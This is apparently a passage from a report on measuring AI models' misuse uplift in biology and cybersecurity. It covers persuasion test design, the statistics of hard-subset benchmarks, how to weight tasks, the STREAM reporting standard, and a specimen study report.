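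The rules of the conversation favoured the AI. Everyone communicated by text, and people couldn't paste in prepared passages. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted result is the better guide to a campaign run by chatbots, because nobody would slow them down. It is a weaker guide to speeches, meetings, or a human team with plenty of prepared text.

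The choice of topics can also hide a model's lead over people. Suppose the model moves weak views by 10 points and entrenched views by 2, while human persuaders move them by 6 and 1.2. The model is two-thirds more persuasive on both, but the gap is 4 points on weak views and only 0.8 on entrenched ones. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 390 participants per group for weak views and 9,800 for entrenched ones. A developer who tested only entrenched views, with 1,000 people per group, would have about a one in seven chance of finding a significant difference, and would probably report that the model was no more persuasive than people.

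## Relating a hard-subset result to the full range of tasks, and reporting it

To estimate a model's effect on voters in general from a persuasion test on entrenched views, a developer also needs to know how many voters have weaker views and how far the model moves them. Similarly, to generalize from any test made up of hard items, a developer needs to know what share of tasks the test excluded and what the result on those tasks would have been.

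The target population is the set of tasks that a claim covers, such as every laboratory problem a novice might meet while making a known virus. Nine countries and the European Union have published joint guidance on automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, acknowledge what the test leaves out, and check that its difficulty suits the intended use. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

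*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves 50 of a test's 100 questions and never solves the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a wider set, the estimate of its accuracy on that set has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider set.

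For a hard subset, the "similar" questions are other hard questions that the same rule would have kept, so even the wider margin of error does not account for the easy questions that the rule removed.

### The excluded-share formula

Li gives a formula that connects the kept items to the target population. If W is the share of the population that the test excludes, then

overall effect = (1 − W) × effect on kept items + W × effect on excluded items

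Suppose a pool of 400 questions represents the target population and an evaluator keeps the 100 hardest, so W is 0.75. On these 100, the control arm scores 30% and the assisted arm 50%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If both arms answer the other 300 questions correctly, the uplift on those is zero and the overall uplift is 0.25 × 20, or 5 points.

A model could also make people worse at easy questions, for example by talking them out of correct answers. The overall effect would be negative only if the uplift on the excluded items were below about −6.7 points (−20 × 0.25/0.75). That seems unlikely but possible. The assisted arm did slightly worse than the control arm on Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, though perhaps only by chance.

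As the excluded share W grows, a smaller opposite effect on the excluded items is enough to reverse the overall result. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks in fields such as search and product recommendation, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have tested. If the effect on the kept items is 20 points and W is 20%, the overall effect turns negative only if the effect on the excluded items is below −80 points. If W is 99.97%, the threshold is −0.006 points.

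An evaluator can narrow the range of possible overall uplift by giving the excluded items to the control arm alone. If people without the model answer 95% of those items correctly, the model can add at most 5 points on them, so the overall uplift is at most 8.75 points.

### When the answer is 20 points and when it is 5

The 20-point figure is the relevant one if the hard items are the bottleneck. Suppose an attack has nine easy steps, at which everyone succeeds, and one step as hard as the kept items. The model raises the attacker's chance of completing the attack from 30% to 50%, or 20 points. Averaging in the nine easy steps would hide most of this increase. With two independent hard steps, the chance rises from 9% to 25%, or 16 points, still far more than 5.

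The 5-point figure instead measures how many more tasks people complete across the whole range. If novices attempt 1,000 tasks spread evenly over the pool, they complete 50 more with the model. This is the right figure for a claim that the model makes novices better at biology in general.

Neither figure applies if the attacker can avoid the hard steps. An attacker who has a route with only easy steps would succeed without the model, so the uplift in completed attacks would be close to zero. A developer who reports 20 points as the effect on an attack should therefore explain why the attacker can't avoid the hard steps.

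### Sampling the excluded items

If an evaluator drops every easy question, reweighting the remaining hard questions can't show how the model would do on the easy ones. Reweighting only corrects for a group that is underrepresented but present. For example, researchers can give more weight to young people's answers when a survey includes too few of them, but not when it includes none.

A statistical model can extrapolate to the excluded items only by making an assumption about them. In the example, access to the AI model multiplies the odds of success on hard questions by 2.33. If it does the same on easy questions that the control arm passes 95% of the time, the uplift on those questions is 2.8 points and the overall uplift is 7.1. That estimate would be wrong if the AI model helps more with some kinds of question than with others.

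Evaluators can replace this assumption with evidence by scoring a random sample of the excluded items. Li suggests this approach for settling comparisons between models, and it works for uplift too. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 of the 300 excluded questions at random, and five people in each arm answer every sampled and every kept question. The control arm scores 90% on the sample and the assisted arm 94%. The kept questions make up a quarter of the total and show an uplift of 20 points, so the overall uplift is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4, or 8 points.

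If all the answers are independent, the 95% interval is about 4 to 12 points. But each person answers several questions, so their answers are related. If this doubles the variance, the interval widens to about 3 to 13 points.

About 85% of that uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the excluded items, because they make up three quarters of the pool but only a third of the answers. An evaluator who wants the most precise overall figure from the same number of answers should collect nearly two thirds of them on excluded items. But if the hard items are the bottleneck, the evaluator should collect more answers on those. When a model works alone and a program grades it, sampling is often unnecessary because running the whole pool costs little.

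Sampling can restore items that the evaluator removed from the pool, but not tasks that were never in it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, and had to assume that scores on hacking tasks gave some indication of how much a model would help with it.

### How much each task should count

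So far, every question in the pool has counted equally. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it may reflect which questions were easy to write more than which problems attackers face. Nobody knows how often each task arises in a real attack.

The weights given to easy, medium and hard tasks can greatly change the overall success rate. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on hacking challenges. Excluding two trivial ones, it solved 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones, or 19% overall. If 70% of an attacker's tasks were easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, the weighted success rate would be 39%. If 10% were easy, 20% medium and 70% hard, it would be 14%.

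One way to choose weights is to ask experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated, for each of a set of hacking tasks from Cybench, the chance of successful malware development if that were the hardest task a model could reliably solve. This method assumes that models rarely solve a hard task while failing easier ones. That was a reasonable assumption for Cybench, but in Irregular's more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

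Expert estimates of uplift also vary more as benchmark tasks get harder, so experts disagree most about the tasks in a hard subset, where their estimates are most needed. Murray and colleagues found this when they had nine experts make estimates, discuss them and estimate again.

Weights can also come from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and which steps they must complete. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and weighted attack techniques by how common they were. These weights reflect what attackers do, but only in detected attempts made with the models of the time. A common technique isn't necessarily a bottleneck. The researchers looked for bottlenecks separately, using incident records and experts' estimates of cost, and call such estimates subjective and dependent on context.

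Murray and colleagues built threat models for nine kinds of cyberattack. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so the threat models multiply the steps' chances of success. This handles bottlenecks better than a weighted average, because one step that nearly always fails makes the whole attack unlikely to succeed. The results still depend on estimates from experts or, in most cases, from language models playing experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

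The third option is to report a range. In the example, the uplift is 20 points on hard questions and 4 on the others. If between 10% and 60% of real tasks are hard, the overall uplift is between 5.6 and 13.6 points. A developer who would add safeguards at 5 points can add them without knowing the exact share. If the threshold is 10 points, the decision depends on whether more than 37.5% of real tasks are hard, which experts can then debate.

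A range is probably the best default. Evaluators can use a threat model to set its limits where incident data exist, as they do for cyberattacks. Biological attacks are too rare to provide enough data, so evaluators have to rely more on experts and should report wider ranges. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on each item whenever that is legal and ethical, which would let readers apply their own weights. For dangerous questions, an evaluator could publish each item's category, difficulty and results without its text.

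### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can make these calculations only if the developer reports how it chose the items. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. These are the ones that matter most for item selection:

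| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | The type of attacker, the weapon and the AI capability of concern |
| Thresholds | Which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether the evaluator set them before the test |
| Example | One item with an answer, and whether its difficulty is typical |
| Items | How many the model answered and, for a shortened test, the original number and how the evaluator chose the subset |
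| Answer key | Who wrote it, who checked it and how they handled ambiguous questions |
| Human baseline | Who took part, with how much time and which resources, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Conclusions | What evidence would have changed them |

McCaslin and colleagues warn that selecting unusually difficult items may set "excessively high performance standards", though they say narrowing a broad test to the capability of concern can make it more relevant. In their sample wording, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. The invented model at the start would pass that threshold with 85% on all 100 questions but fall far below it with 25% on the hard 20. An evaluator who filters the items has to reset the threshold using a human baseline on the kept items.

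STREAM's criteria cover how the evaluator chose a subset, but not the results on the items left out. STREAM also doesn't assess the quality of the evaluation, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a badly chosen test, though readers would be better able to notice.

### How three model reports compared with it

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate it. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none.

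Individual evaluations did worse than this combined score. The best-documented one in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or specific results that would have changed the conclusion. The Claude report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't judge how hard they were.

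The reports also show that question format changes difficulty, and that an easier format can hide a gap between models. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required models to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored experts on three of six tests. But Reed and colleagues point out that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favours the model.

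Three reports from the spring of 2025 can't show how developers report today, and the three researchers had to use judgement in grading them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but covers AI benchmarks in general. It examined about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the study looked for. Software gathered most of this information, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

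### A specimen report

A developer can report the main facts about item selection in one paragraph. This specimen uses the invented study of 400 questions:

> The pool contained 400 virology troubleshooting questions, written by specialists to cover the problems a novice would meet in making a known virus. Before the study, three models from different companies attempted every question, and the evaluator kept the 100 (25%) that at most one of them solved. The three did not include the tested model or any related model. The evaluator also drew 50 of the 300 excluded questions at random. The participants were 100 science students without virology training. The 50 in the control arm could use the internet, and the 50 in the assisted arm could use both the internet and the model. Each student answered 10 kept and 5 excluded questions, with 30 minutes for each question. On the kept questions,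 the control arm scored 30% and the assisted arm 50%, an uplift of 20 points (95% interval 12 to 28). On the excluded questions, they scored 90% and 94%, an uplift of 4 points (−3 to 11). Weighting all 400 questions equally gives an overall uplift of 8 points (3 to 13), but nobody knows how often each problem arises in practice. Experts found wrong answer keys for 4 kept questions, and no student in either arm gave the keyed answer to any of them. They found no wrong keys among the sampled excluded questions. Dropping the 4 questions raises the uplift on kept questions to 21 points and leaves the overall figure at 8. The results support the claim that the model helps science students answer difficult troubleshooting questions, but do not show whether it helps them complete the work in a laboratory.
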